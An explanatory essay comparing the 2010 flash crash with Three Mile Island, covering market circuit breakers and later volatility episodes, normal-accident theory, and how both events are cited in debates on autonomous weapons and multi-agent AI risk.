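On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other venues carried on. A trial that began in June 2010 required all venues to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The share's main exchange then restarted trading with an auction. In September the exchanges extended the trial to the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, and to some ETFs.

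These pauses had an awkward flaw. One mistaken trade could stop a share for five minutes, and the pause did nothing to prevent that trade. The committee recommended adding limits on the price itself, and the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* announced the result, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the agency approved in May 2012. If *R* is a share's average price over the previous five minutes and *p* is the permitted move, trades can take place only between:

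R × (1 − p) and R × (1 + p)

For most large companies *p* is 5 percent, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have gone from about $40 to a cent in a few minutes. A share can still fall a long way in steps, because the average follows the price down.

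The exchanges also banned stub quotes, so market makers now have to keep their bids and offers within a set percentage of the best price. The rule prevents trades at absurd prices, but it doesn't make anyone buy much in a crash. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee doubted that stricter duties would help, since even the old specialists' obligations had done little in extreme conditions. It suggested that exchanges might pay more to traders who post orders in turbulent markets and charge more to those who trade against them.

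The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and FINRA, does not include that idea in its list of post-crash reforms, nor does it list any new duties for high-frequency traders to stay in a falling market. The withdrawal of buyers did more damage than stub quotes, and the new rules deal with it only indirectly, by giving buyers time to come back.

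Clearer cancellation rules may have helped a little here, because some firms had stopped buying during the crash for fear that exchanges would cancel their trades. The exchanges didn't decide how far from normal a price had to be for a trade to be cancelled until that evening. Rules adopted in September 2010 set this threshold in advance. In an event affecting more than 20 securities, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from a reference price. Firms could then judge whether their purchases were likely to stand while prices were still falling.

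### Market-wide halts, order checks and the audit trail

American exchanges have had market-wide halts since 1988, the year after the 1987 crash. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which the flash crash did not quite reach. Reaching it would not have halted trading, because the rules did not allow a 10 percent halt after 2:30 p.m.

Under the rules approved in 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. The broad market was down 9 to 10 percent at its lowest on 6 May, which would have triggered the 7 percent halt. But the 7 and 13 percent halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so neither would operate in Cliff and Northrop's scenario. The price bands on individual shares would be the main protection left.

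In November 2010 the SEC also banned "naked access", in which brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange. Brokers must now screen orders for obvious errors and enforce credit limits first. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash. The rule would not have stopped the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, because that sale was deliberate and took place in the futures market, which the SEC does not regulate.

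The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee asked whether regulators should ever let a large order's algorithm keep selling far below the current price "without a pause for human review". The CFTC proposed detailed rules on automated trading in 2015, withdrew them in 2020, and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

The consolidated audit trail addresses a different problem, the slowness of the investigation, which took nearly five months to produce its findings. Traders made more than 17 million trades between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. that day. The records were spread across dozens of places, with clocks that staff had to reconcile, and one exchange's system could take ten days to fill a request. There was no single record of orders away from the best price, most of which never trade. The audit trail follows each order from entry to trade or cancellation. It can help regulators explain a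 crash or catch a spoofer afterwards, but it cannot stop either.

### 24 August 2015

The first serious test of the safeguards came on a Monday morning, after fears about China's economy had pushed down markets abroad. SPY, the large S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts in individual securities that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs.

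The pattern resembled 2010, with heavy selling into a thin order book. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility* reports that in the opening minutes, shares of the largest companies traded at more than five times their normal volume, while orders near the best price were down by more than 70 percent, and by more than 90 percent for exchange-traded products. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the ETF halts to a surge in volume and a retreat by the usual liquidity providers.

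SPY had fallen by more than 7 percent, but the market-wide halt did not trigger because the published S&P 500 was down only 5.2 percent at its lowest. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and the New York Stock Exchange, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, was running late. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its shares in the index, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

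The price bands had problems of their own. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent soon after opening, and only one of the six was paused, while trading in many ETFs was halted repeatedly. Business Recorder reported that the rules had avoided the mass trade cancellations of 2010, but that so many halts may have slowed the recovery. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, said the bands had worked and blamed other trading rules rather than the design of ETFs. ICI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the exchanges' later analysis partly supports it.

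According to an SEC document, most halts occurred in securities that had no trade in the opening auction. For these, the exchanges had set the first price band around the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. If an ETF is worth $49, but the only bid is $20 and the only offer is $50, the midpoint is $35, and a 10 percent band around it runs from $31.50 to $38.50. Nobody can trade the fund near its value, so a return to normal prices sets off repeated halts. The exchanges changed the method in July 2016.

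### March 2020

Falls of 7 percent in the S&P 500 triggered the market-wide halts on four days in March 2020, during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

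More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. However, its members were judging their own rules, and the figures mainly show that trading became steadier after the halts, which might have happened without them.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It finds that prices swung more and the gap between bids and offers widened just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Halts are meant to encourage roughly this kind of buying, but they could not be expected to reverse a fall caused by a pandemic.

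One link between the markets was slow because the Chicago exchange did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, whereas the E-mini's final plunge on 6 May 2010 had taken only seconds. About 4,400 contracts traded during the delay.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

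Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, which economists call the magnet effect. Something similar happened on 19 October 1987, when the SEC's chairman mentioned a possible temporary halt in trading. Carlson reports that rumours of a closure followed and set off more sales.

The early American halts may have had the same problem. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour with the Dow down 4.5 percent. When trading resumed, the Dow quickly fell to the second threshold, about 7 percent down, and the market closed for the day. Investigators thought that setting the two thresholds so close together might have added to the selling. In January 2016, China introduced halts at 5 and 7 percent, the second lasting for the rest of the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that they failed to steady the market on either of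 the two days they were triggered. Regulators suspended them within the week.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the effect arises without panic. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares know they will be unable to sell during a halt, so they cut their holdings as one approaches. Prices then swing more, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports this prediction. In an MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen also questioned whether the market needed to stop so often during a major economic shock.

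Exchanges interpret March 2020 differently. Their trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group adds that the index fell by 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and that on 16 March it stopped short of the next one, at 13 percent.

Four halts are a small sample, and three of them came within six minutes of the opening, leaving the index little time to approach the threshold. Only the 18 March halt, which followed a two-hour slide, gives a reasonable test. The magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, not where they go afterwards, so the group's other argument, that prices kept falling after the 7 percent halts, does not count against it. American and Chinese experience suggests that the danger is greatest when a second, longer closure is set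 just below the first, and the present American thresholds are further apart.

### The rules in 2026

The SEC made the market-wide halts permanent in 2022, with the thresholds unchanged. After a 15-minute halt, futures now restart five minutes before shares, so that futures prices can guide the reopening.

In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years to the audit trail, because of worries about privacy and data theft. Investigators can still follow an account's orders, but they have to get the owner's name from a broker. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for sharing the audit trail's costs.

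The price bands and market-wide halts were designed for trading between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m., and the reforms of 2010 to 2012 hardly considered longer hours. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, to trade shares for 23 hours each weekday, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have planned similar hours. Futures have separate overnight limits, which the E-mini reached before three of the four halts in March 2020.

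Trading outside regular hours is usually thin. In January 2020 investors traded only about a million shares of SPY before the 9:30 opening each day. Overnight trading could make Cliff and Northrop's scenario less likely, because American shares could recover before Tokyo opened. It could also allow a flash crash at three in the morning in New York, when few of the people who would need to check the data and restart the programs are at work.

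## What accident theory says about markets, and how the two events compare

People were comparing markets with reactors before the flash crash. Richard Bookstaber had managed risk at the Wall Street firms Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers. In his book *A Demon of Our Own Design* (2007), he argued that markets had become so complex, and trading so fast, that minor events could have catastrophic consequences. He noted that American output varied from year to year about half as much as it had 50 years earlier, yet financial crises were getting worse. If the economy was producing smaller shocks, he reasoned, the danger had to come from the way people had built the markets.

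In October 2007 he made the same case to a congressional committee, in testimony that a magazine later reprinted as *Fighting Demons* (2008). He said that a minor fault at Three Mile Island had grown into a meltdown because the system was complex. In finance, he thought, complexity came mainly from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Banks had packaged risky mortgages together with company bonds, so trouble with the mortgages dragged down the bonds too. According to the hearing's record, *Systemic Risk* (2008), the committee's chairman, Barney Frank, said that some people now told him they had seen this coming. Frank had asked them for any letter in which they had warned somebody, and had received none.

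Bookstaber traced tight coupling mostly to borrowing. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $90 million to buy $100 million of bonds. If the bonds fall by 5 percent, the fund has lost half its own money. Its lenders allow it to hold only ten times its own money in bonds, so it must sell $45 million of them, which pushes the price down again and forces other funds to sell.

Bookstaber wanted limits on borrowing and on new financial products, and circuit breakers to interrupt a spiral of selling. He wrongly credited circuit breakers with stopping the crash of 1987, since the American market-wide halts date from 1988. Explanations of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 have hardly mentioned borrowing. But he had also described "mechanistic trading", in which programs sell because prices have fallen, and stop-loss orders did this during the Flash Crash.

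### The sandpile argument

In April 2015, days after Navinder Sarao's arrest, the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall, author of a book on physics and finance, compared the two events in *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, an article for the magazine Nautilus. They argued that it was a mistake to ask whether Sarao or the mutual fund had caused the crash.

Some researchers have compared the market to a pile of sand. Grains drop onto it one at a time, and nearly all stay where they land, until one dislodges another and part of the pile slides. That grain was no heavier than the rest; the pile slid because it had become too steep. Physicists call this self-organized criticality, because the pile becomes unstable without anyone adjusting it. On this view, the grain at Three Mile Island was the stopped feedwater pump. On 6 May 2010 it could have been the sale of 75,000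 contracts, Sarao's orders or something else.

Clearfield and Weatherall had good reason to look beyond the large sell order that triggered the crash. If one large order could move a healthy market by 5 percent, such moves would be common. Order book data support their view, since the E-mini had lost more than half its waiting buy orders before the sale began.

But they went too far in treating the triggers as interchangeable. The sale was unusually large, and the same company had once spread a similar one over several hours without a crash. Unlike a grain of sand, a seller can choose how fast to sell. The comparison fits Three Mile Island even less well, because nothing there had been building up like the slope of a sandpile. The misleading light, the faulty training and the position of the relief valve had been the same for months.

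The article also cites the physicist Didier Sornette in support, though his work doesn't fit the sandpile model well. Large and small avalanches in a sandpile have the same cause, but Sornette thinks the largest market falls have different causes from smaller ones and belong to a separate class, which he calls "dragon-kings". In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he attributes them to herding and borrowing that build up during a bubble, and says his group warned of several in advance.

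Another test looked for "critical slowing down", in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* examined three American and two European markets and found no such slowing before crashes. It did find that prices had become steadily more variable, which suggests bigger shocks rather than a market that any small shock could tip over. A true sandpile is always near its tipping point, so it might show no change before an avalanche. But Clearfield and Weatherall wrote that markets reach the dangerous state only rarely, in which case recovery should have slowed as they approached it. Neither study was about falls that last minutes, so the evidence against Clearfield and Weatherall is indirect.

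Their practical advice still holds despite these objections. Regulators can see when few buyers are waiting, even though they cannot know which order will start a crash. Clearfield later co-wrote *Meltdown*, a book based on Perrow's theory. In its review, Publishers Weekly found the book's analysis enlightening but its recommendations much weaker.

### Inside a trading firm

Perrow wrote little about markets. *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor* (Harford, 2011) reports his view that bankers and their regulators should have been paying attention to safety engineering. But Perrow denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident. He blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers, much as he had blamed Bhopal and Chernobyl on avoidable mistakes.

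Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, argue that Perrow's theory fits automated trading much better. With colleagues at Copenhagen Business School, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They found that automated trading is complex because there are many venues and because trading programs monitor the same order books and respond to one another, so simple programs can together produce results nobody planned. They found it tightly coupled because the fastest programs react in millionths of a second. They also thought the flash crash supported Perrow's warning about safeguards, because firms' automatic pauses drove prices down further. Those pauses did have that effect, but the Chicago exchange's own pause came just as the E-mini stopped falling.

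Unlike a reactor, a market has no control room. Min and Borch point out that Perrow and the researchers who studied high-reliability organizations mostly treated a plant or an organization as isolated from its surroundings. The closest match to a market in Perrow's book is a missile warning system, where each side monitors the other.

The firm they studied most closely was Tyler Capital, a London company of about 50 people that trades futures, mostly in Chicago, with a machine-learning system that devises its own strategies. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables the firm relied on, although the network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. Tyler's computers in the exchange's data centre near Chicago could keep trading, but the staff in London could no longer follow their orders closely. They decided their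 slower backup tool was not good enough, and after almost half an hour they used the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. When the cable service returned about twelve hours later, they checked every order and then reviewed how they had handled the failure.

Min and Borch recommend this kind of caution to other firms. Tyler had treated a small fault as a serious one and let the head of trading, who best understood the problem, take charge. In 2018 the firm also hired lawyers to stage an imaginary disaster followed by a mock lawsuit, and it had to relax some of its controls to make the disaster possible.

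One careful firm cannot show that its habits prevent accidents, and Min and Borch accept that Tyler had probably gone further than most firms in adopting them. They see a larger problem when every firm is careful in the same way. A sailor who aborts a landing on an aircraft carrier rarely endangers anyone, but when many trading firms stop at once, as they did on 6 May, sellers have hardly anyone to sell to.

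Min and Borch therefore also want market-wide rules, including a stronger duty on market makers to stay in the market when prices are falling. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement but waived it in extreme volatility, when buyers matter most. Min and Borch acknowledge that a duty to stay conflicts with the freedom to use a kill switch, and they leave regulators to balance the two.

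### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, dormant code in the systems of Knight Capital, a major American trading firm, unexpectedly became active and sent out millions of mistaken orders. Knight did not stop the orders in time and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought it. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

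Min and Borch treat Knight's collapse as a normal accident on the scale of one firm, but it looks more like what Perrow called a component failure, because one firm's software did the wrong thing and the loss followed directly. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, but the market kept working. Withdrawing at once would have been good for Knight and for everyone else, so the conflict that worried Min and Borch did not arise. A rule the SEC adopted after the flash crash already required brokers to screen their orders, but it depended on each firm's checks working.

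### Price jumps too fast for people

Some price moves end before anyone could reach a kill switch. The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 and found 18,520 moves of more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, each made up of at least ten steps in the same direction. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realize that her king is in checkmate. They published the work in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, after a 2012 version called *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*.

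The sizes of the moves that lasted more than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which each doubling in size makes a move rarer by the same factor. When the researchers added shorter moves, the pattern broke down. They inferred that people drop out at those speeds and leave the market to machines. Their model explains why this might produce sudden jumps. If *N* traders each look at the last *m* price moves, the model gives them about 2^(m+1) different strategies to choose from, so the number of strategies per trader is:

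η = 2^(m+1) / N

Very fast trading programs have to be simple, which makes them more likely to act alike. If 100 traders each look back nine price moves, there are 1,024 possible strategies, or about ten for each trader, and few traders act alike. If they look back only three moves, there are only 16 strategies, with about six traders using each. Whole groups then buy or sell at the same instant, and the price jumps.

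The earlier version gave the frequency of these events as "more than one per trading day on average". Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, calculated that there were about 14 a day, and doubted that events so common should be called "black swans", a term for rare events that nobody expects. The 14 were spread over many companies, so they were still unusual for most shares.

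A more serious criticism is that many mini flash crashes did not require machines to react to one another. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found 5,529 of these events in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 percent of them, a single market order, which a person or a program could have sent, moved the best price by at least half a percent. Braun and colleagues thought the number of orders waiting in the book mattered more. In 2008 Goldman Sachs shares, whose order book had many gaps, had 124 of these events, while Apple shares, whose book was full, had nine.

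Their data recorded times only to the second, a weakness in a study of such short price moves. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used records with much finer timing for 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Almost a third of the 2021 total came from American Airlines shares on one day in January, when investors who had bet on falling prices were rushing to buy. In both years, the gap between bids and offers tended to widen just before an event, and the biggest price jumps came with low trading volume. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that prices jump when traders of any kind cancel their orders and leave gaps in the order book.

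Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial institutions, and compared the jumps to tiny cracks that appear before part of an aircraft breaks off. Thin order books during the banking crisis explain the pattern more simply. The later studies still leave a problem for anyone supervising such markets, because a jump that lasts half a second is too fast for a person to stop, even if a person started it.

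### The case that markets had become safer

Kumiega, Sterijevski and Van Vliet (2016) disagree with most of this in *Beyond the Flash Crash*, arguing that from an engineering point of view the risk of a market breakdown "has never been lower".

The paper's estimate assumes five large exchanges, each handling 300 million messages a day, or about 380 billion a year in total. The paper prints 3.8 trillion, but its result matches 380 billion. News reports suggested 31 mishaps in the year to 31 July 2012. If each involved 10,000 bad messages, the error rate was about 0.8 per million. Six Sigma, a common standard for very high quality in manufacturing, allows 3.4 per million.

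The year that Kumiega and colleagues studied ended the day before Knight Capital's failure. Knight sent millions of bad orders, and including even two million of them would raise the error rate to about six per million, well outside the standard. The error rate also doesn't capture what went wrong in the flash crash. The algorithm that sold 75,000 contracts followed its instructions, as did most of the programs that stopped buying, so there could have been almost no faulty messages that afternoon. Kumiega and colleagues acknowledge that breakdowns can come from "unexpected interactions between otherwise safe components".

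They have better evidence in the New York Stock Exchange's failure of 8 July 2015. Trading there stopped for three and a half hours, and investors barely noticed because brokers sent their orders to other exchanges. Min and Borch count the large number of venues as a source of complexity, but in this case the other venues served as backups. Having several exchanges does little to help when buyers leave all of them at once, and on 24 August that year heavy selling still set off repeated trading halts.

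### The two events side by side

| | Three Mile Island | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into air lines | Most plausibly, a sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts that took no account of price |
| Hidden state | How much water covered the core | How many buyers would stay as prices fell |
| Speed | Four failures within 13 seconds, damage to the fuel after about two hours | A 5 percent fall in about four and a half minutes |
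| Human role | Operators cut back the automatic injection of water | People chose the algorithm's settings, and later had to check data and restart programs |
| What stopped the failure | Operators closed the block valve, added water and, after nearly 16 hours, restored steady cooling | Buyers returned, during or soon after a five-second pause |
| Reversibility | None for the melted fuel | Most prices recovered within about 15 minutes, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
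| Lasting harm | A lost reactor, a cleanup of about $1 billion and no detectable effect on physical health | Losses for some investors and little measurable damage to the economy |

The two events are most alike in that each involved a critical quantity that was hidden. The operators at Three Mile Island used the pressurizer level as a stand-in for the water in the core, and the mutual fund's algorithm used trading volume as a stand-in for buyers. Both stand-ins usually work, but here they rose while the water and the buyers were running out. The operators responded by adding less water and the algorithm by selling more, which made each shortage worse.

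In both events, people also had trouble deciding which numbers to believe. Operators at Three Mile Island dismissed true readings as instrument faults and carried on with a mistaken plan, while on 6 May trading firms suspected that real prices were bad data and stopped trading.

People had much more time to act at Three Mile Island than in the Flash Crash, a difference that calling both systems "tightly coupled" obscures. The reactor crew had long enough to save the core but did not understand what was happening to it. On 6 May, even someone who understood everything that was happening would have had only minutes to act. The most helpful changes would therefore have been clearer instruments at the reactor and a way to slow trading in the market.

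Slowing down is also much easier in a market. An exchange can suspend trading for five seconds or fifteen minutes, and nothing physical gets worse in the meantime. A reactor cannot be paused this way, because its fuel keeps producing decay heat while the operators work out what to do.

The two events also did different kinds of damage. Nobody gains when fuel melts, but when a panicked investor sells a $40 share for $30, much of the loss is a transfer to the buyer. Borch cites an estimate by the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, that the fall triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. If those investors had sold at 10 percent below the day's closing prices, they would have lost more than $200 million. Such losses matter a great deal to the people who sold, but most of the 380 financial advisers surveyed by the investment company BlackRock said the crash had hardly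 affected them. Borch also reports a study in which investors were more uncertain, and trading was more expensive, for at least two weeks after the crash, though the Greek debt crisis may explain some of that.

The two events support conflicting conclusions about human control. At Three Mile Island, operators overrode an automatic system that had correctly started the pumps. On 6 May, an automatic system kept selling into a collapsing market without anyone stopping it.

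## How the two events are used in arguments about weapons and AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the flash crash in a two-page box in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. Paul Scharre made Three Mile Island a central case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had earlier led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Many others have since used one event or the other, and they do not always reach the same conclusions.

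### Sound parts and unsafe wholes

Bostrom concluded from the crash that "interactions between individually simple components" can have complicated and unexpected effects. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a category of failure. The paper catalogues risks from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, for people drafting safety standards. It distinguishes isolated failures, where the harm matches the fault, as when a model that produces falsehoods misinforms its users, from system failures, where the harm comes from the way the parts interact. Its first example of a system failure is the flash crash, in which it describes each trading algorithm as "individually working as intended".

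If that is right, testing AI systems one at a time cannot establish that they are safe together. The inference is sound, but the crash is an imperfect example. The program that sold 75,000 contracts ran as configured, and its settings ignored price and time. An engineer could have objected to those settings without knowing anything about the other traders, and the same company had taken price and time into account in its earlier large sale. The trading firms' automatic pauses are a better example, because each was a sensible precaution for the firm that used it, but together they left sellers with almost no buyers.

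*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a cleaner example from 2011, when two simple bots on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook. If one bot always charges 0.998 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other always charges 1.27 times its rival's, the price is multiplied by about 1.267 every round. A $100 book would then pass $24 million after 53 rounds, even though each rule makes sense against an ordinary competitor.

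Bostrom's second lesson fits the selling algorithm more closely. People gave the algorithm an instruction based on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. That assumption is normally sound, but the algorithm kept following the instruction after it had failed. The lesson would apply even if no other algorithm had been trading, because it concerns only one program and its users. People can make the same mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island acted for two hours on the assumption that a full pressurizer meant a full reactor.

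Other writers have claimed much more. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a timeline of AI failures, includes the entry "Complex AI stock trading software caused a trillion dollar flash crash." *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says that trading algorithms "operating without sufficient oversight" caused it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the crash and reprints part of the Nautilus article. The trillion dollars was a fall in the paper value of shares, and shares recovered most of that value within about 15 minutes. The largest sale followed a fixed rule people had chosen, which few would call AI.

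*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a paper on AI trading, blames the crash on "homogeneous algorithmic systems" that all followed similar strategies, and cites Kirilenko and colleagues for its account. But the trading records in their study suggest that the selling sped up because two different strategies reinforced each other. The mutual fund's program sold in proportion to volume, while high-frequency traders bought and quickly resold. Similarity is a much better explanation for why buyers later withdrew. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the more careful claim that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but did not cause it.

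### Were the 2010 programs too simple to matter?

Bostrom raised this objection himself. He called his retelling of the Flash Crash "a digression", because the programs "were not particularly intelligent or sophisticated" and the danger they created was fundamentally different from the danger from superintelligence.

The usual reply is that more capable systems would make matters worse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if AI lets algorithms do more and interact more widely, the unexpected effects "could be much greater". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* adds that AI agents would have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbance like the one in 2010, and might even cause one deliberately. Cliff and Northrop argue that even someone with perfect knowledge of every part of a market might be unable to predict what the whole will do, and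 that programs that learn from experience also change over time.

These replies keep the crash relevant. If simple programs can surprise the people who run them, nobody should assume that complicated ones won't. But a more capable program could also avoid the fault of 2010. An agent that understood why a fund wanted to hedge might well have stopped selling, or asked somebody, once the price had dropped 5 percent. Such agents might also all have stopped buying at the same moment. The crash is evidence about interaction, but it leaves open whether cleverer participants would make a market steadier or more fragile. It is not evidence about machines whose aims conflict with their owners', so Bostrom was right to call it a digression in a book about superintelligence.

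### Flash war

Scharre makes the best-known military argument from the crash. In Foreign Policy (2018) he wrote that regulators had managed the risk with circuit breakers, "but battlefields lack these fail-safes". He explained his reasoning more fully in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Machines react faster than people, so a military that keeps people in every decision risks losing to one that does not. Each side therefore speeds up, even if it has doubts. Neither can test its systems against the enemy's, because it doesn't know what the enemy will do. Fighting could then escalate before anyone understood it, and there would be no way to pause it.

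*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise describes a possible "spiral of attacks and counter-attacks" too fast for people to interrupt. A fictional scenario from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, suggests that such a spiral could start without fully autonomous weapons. In the story, China has linked its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems to an AI adviser, which can raise their readiness by itself. A Vietnamese fishing boat sinks a Chinese vessel carrying secret equipment, and ten minutes later an American carrier group enters the area. Raising the readiness of the linked systems can look like the start of an attack, even if it harms nobody.

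One objection to comparing the Flash Crash with a flash war is that a market crash can be undone. Prices recovered, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Writers on flash war accept this and treat it as a reason for more worry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that market crashes "only affect money", whereas autonomous weapons could escalate violence. This is a good reason to think a flash war would do more harm, but it doesn't show that one is likely. The exchanges also cancelled the trades that evening, too late to stop the crash, and the fear that they might do so had kept some buyers away while prices were falling.

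It is harder to judge whether military systems would react to one another as trading programs do. Trading programs continuously watch and respond to the same prices, while most weapons are idle most of the time. Missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take days, so much of warfare has slack that an electronic market lacks. Scharre acknowledges some of this, noting that navies have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s but have rarely used them in automatic mode in conflicts. He still expects the area of warfare in which machines fight at their own speed to grow over several decades.

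His point about timeouts is stronger than the comparison with circuit breakers suggests. The five-second pause stopped all E-mini trading because one exchange ran that market, but no pause in an individual share covered every exchange. Two armed forces are more like the share market, since a pause by one side leaves the other free to continue. Hostile governments would have to agree on a halt in advance and trust each other to keep it.

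### Who should stop the machines?

Defense One (2015) used the Flash Crash to argue for keeping people involved in decisions. It compared the crash with a night in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Defense One concluded that a person in the loop works as a "human circuit breaker".

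Bostrom's third lesson, nearly the opposite, is that builders of dangerous systems should install automatic safeguards beforehand and not rely on somebody watching. He drew it from the exchange's pause, which was automatic because its designers had foreseen that prices might move too fast for people to respond. The events of 6 May favor his view, since the E-mini's final plunge took only seconds. But automatic safeguards can also do harm, as the trading firms' own pauses did that afternoon.

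Petrov's case was different because he had several minutes and evidence from outside the system. He knew that the satellites were new and might not work. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars detected nothing. The crew at Three Mile Island had much longer and also had independent evidence, in the hot pipe below the relief valve, but they explained it away. A person in the loop helps when they have time to think and information that the fault has not affected, but only if they believe that information.

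In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that an automatic system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether that was still true, since developers can train language models to be cautious and to consider the stakes. Such a model might flag a report of five missiles as suspicious, but it would still need something like the ground radars to distinguish a false alarm from a real attack.

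### Three Mile Island and supervised weapons

In his CNAS report, Scharre calls Three Mile Island "the textbook example of a normal accident". He argues that autonomous weapons are also complex and tightly coupled, so they will eventually fail in ways nobody predicted. He adds that the people supervising them may not understand the failure in time to intervene.

Several details in his account of the accident are wrong. He says the reactor's control rods were graphite, but they used a silver alloy, and graphite doesn't absorb neutrons well enough to control a reactor. He says the relief valve's light failed, but it correctly showed that the power to the valve was off. He also says a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 13 seconds, but this took more than an hour.

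More seriously, Scharre doesn't mention that the operators cut back pumps that an automatic system had correctly started, which the President's Commission considered decisive. He says only that some of their corrective actions turned out to be wrong. With this fact included, the accident strongly supports his claim that people nominally in charge of a machine may not control it, but weakens his claim that putting a person in charge makes a weapon safer. Scharre also writes that the crew "simply could not have known better", but the crew at Davis-Besse had found their own stuck valve in about twenty minutes.

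Scharre's best argument, which does not depend on the reactor, is that thousands of copies of a program could make the same mistake at once. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so, because people make different mistakes. A flaw in the program might therefore cause what Scharre calls "mass fratricide". That seems right, although people who share the same training are less varied than he assumes. For example, operators at two plants cut back the same kind of pumps after misleading readings from the same kind of gauge.

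Scharre's military example comes from the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar. A separate system for recognizing friendly aircraft should have caught the mistake, but it didn't. The Patriot needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator accepted the machine's identification. The battery fired, killing the Tornado's crew.

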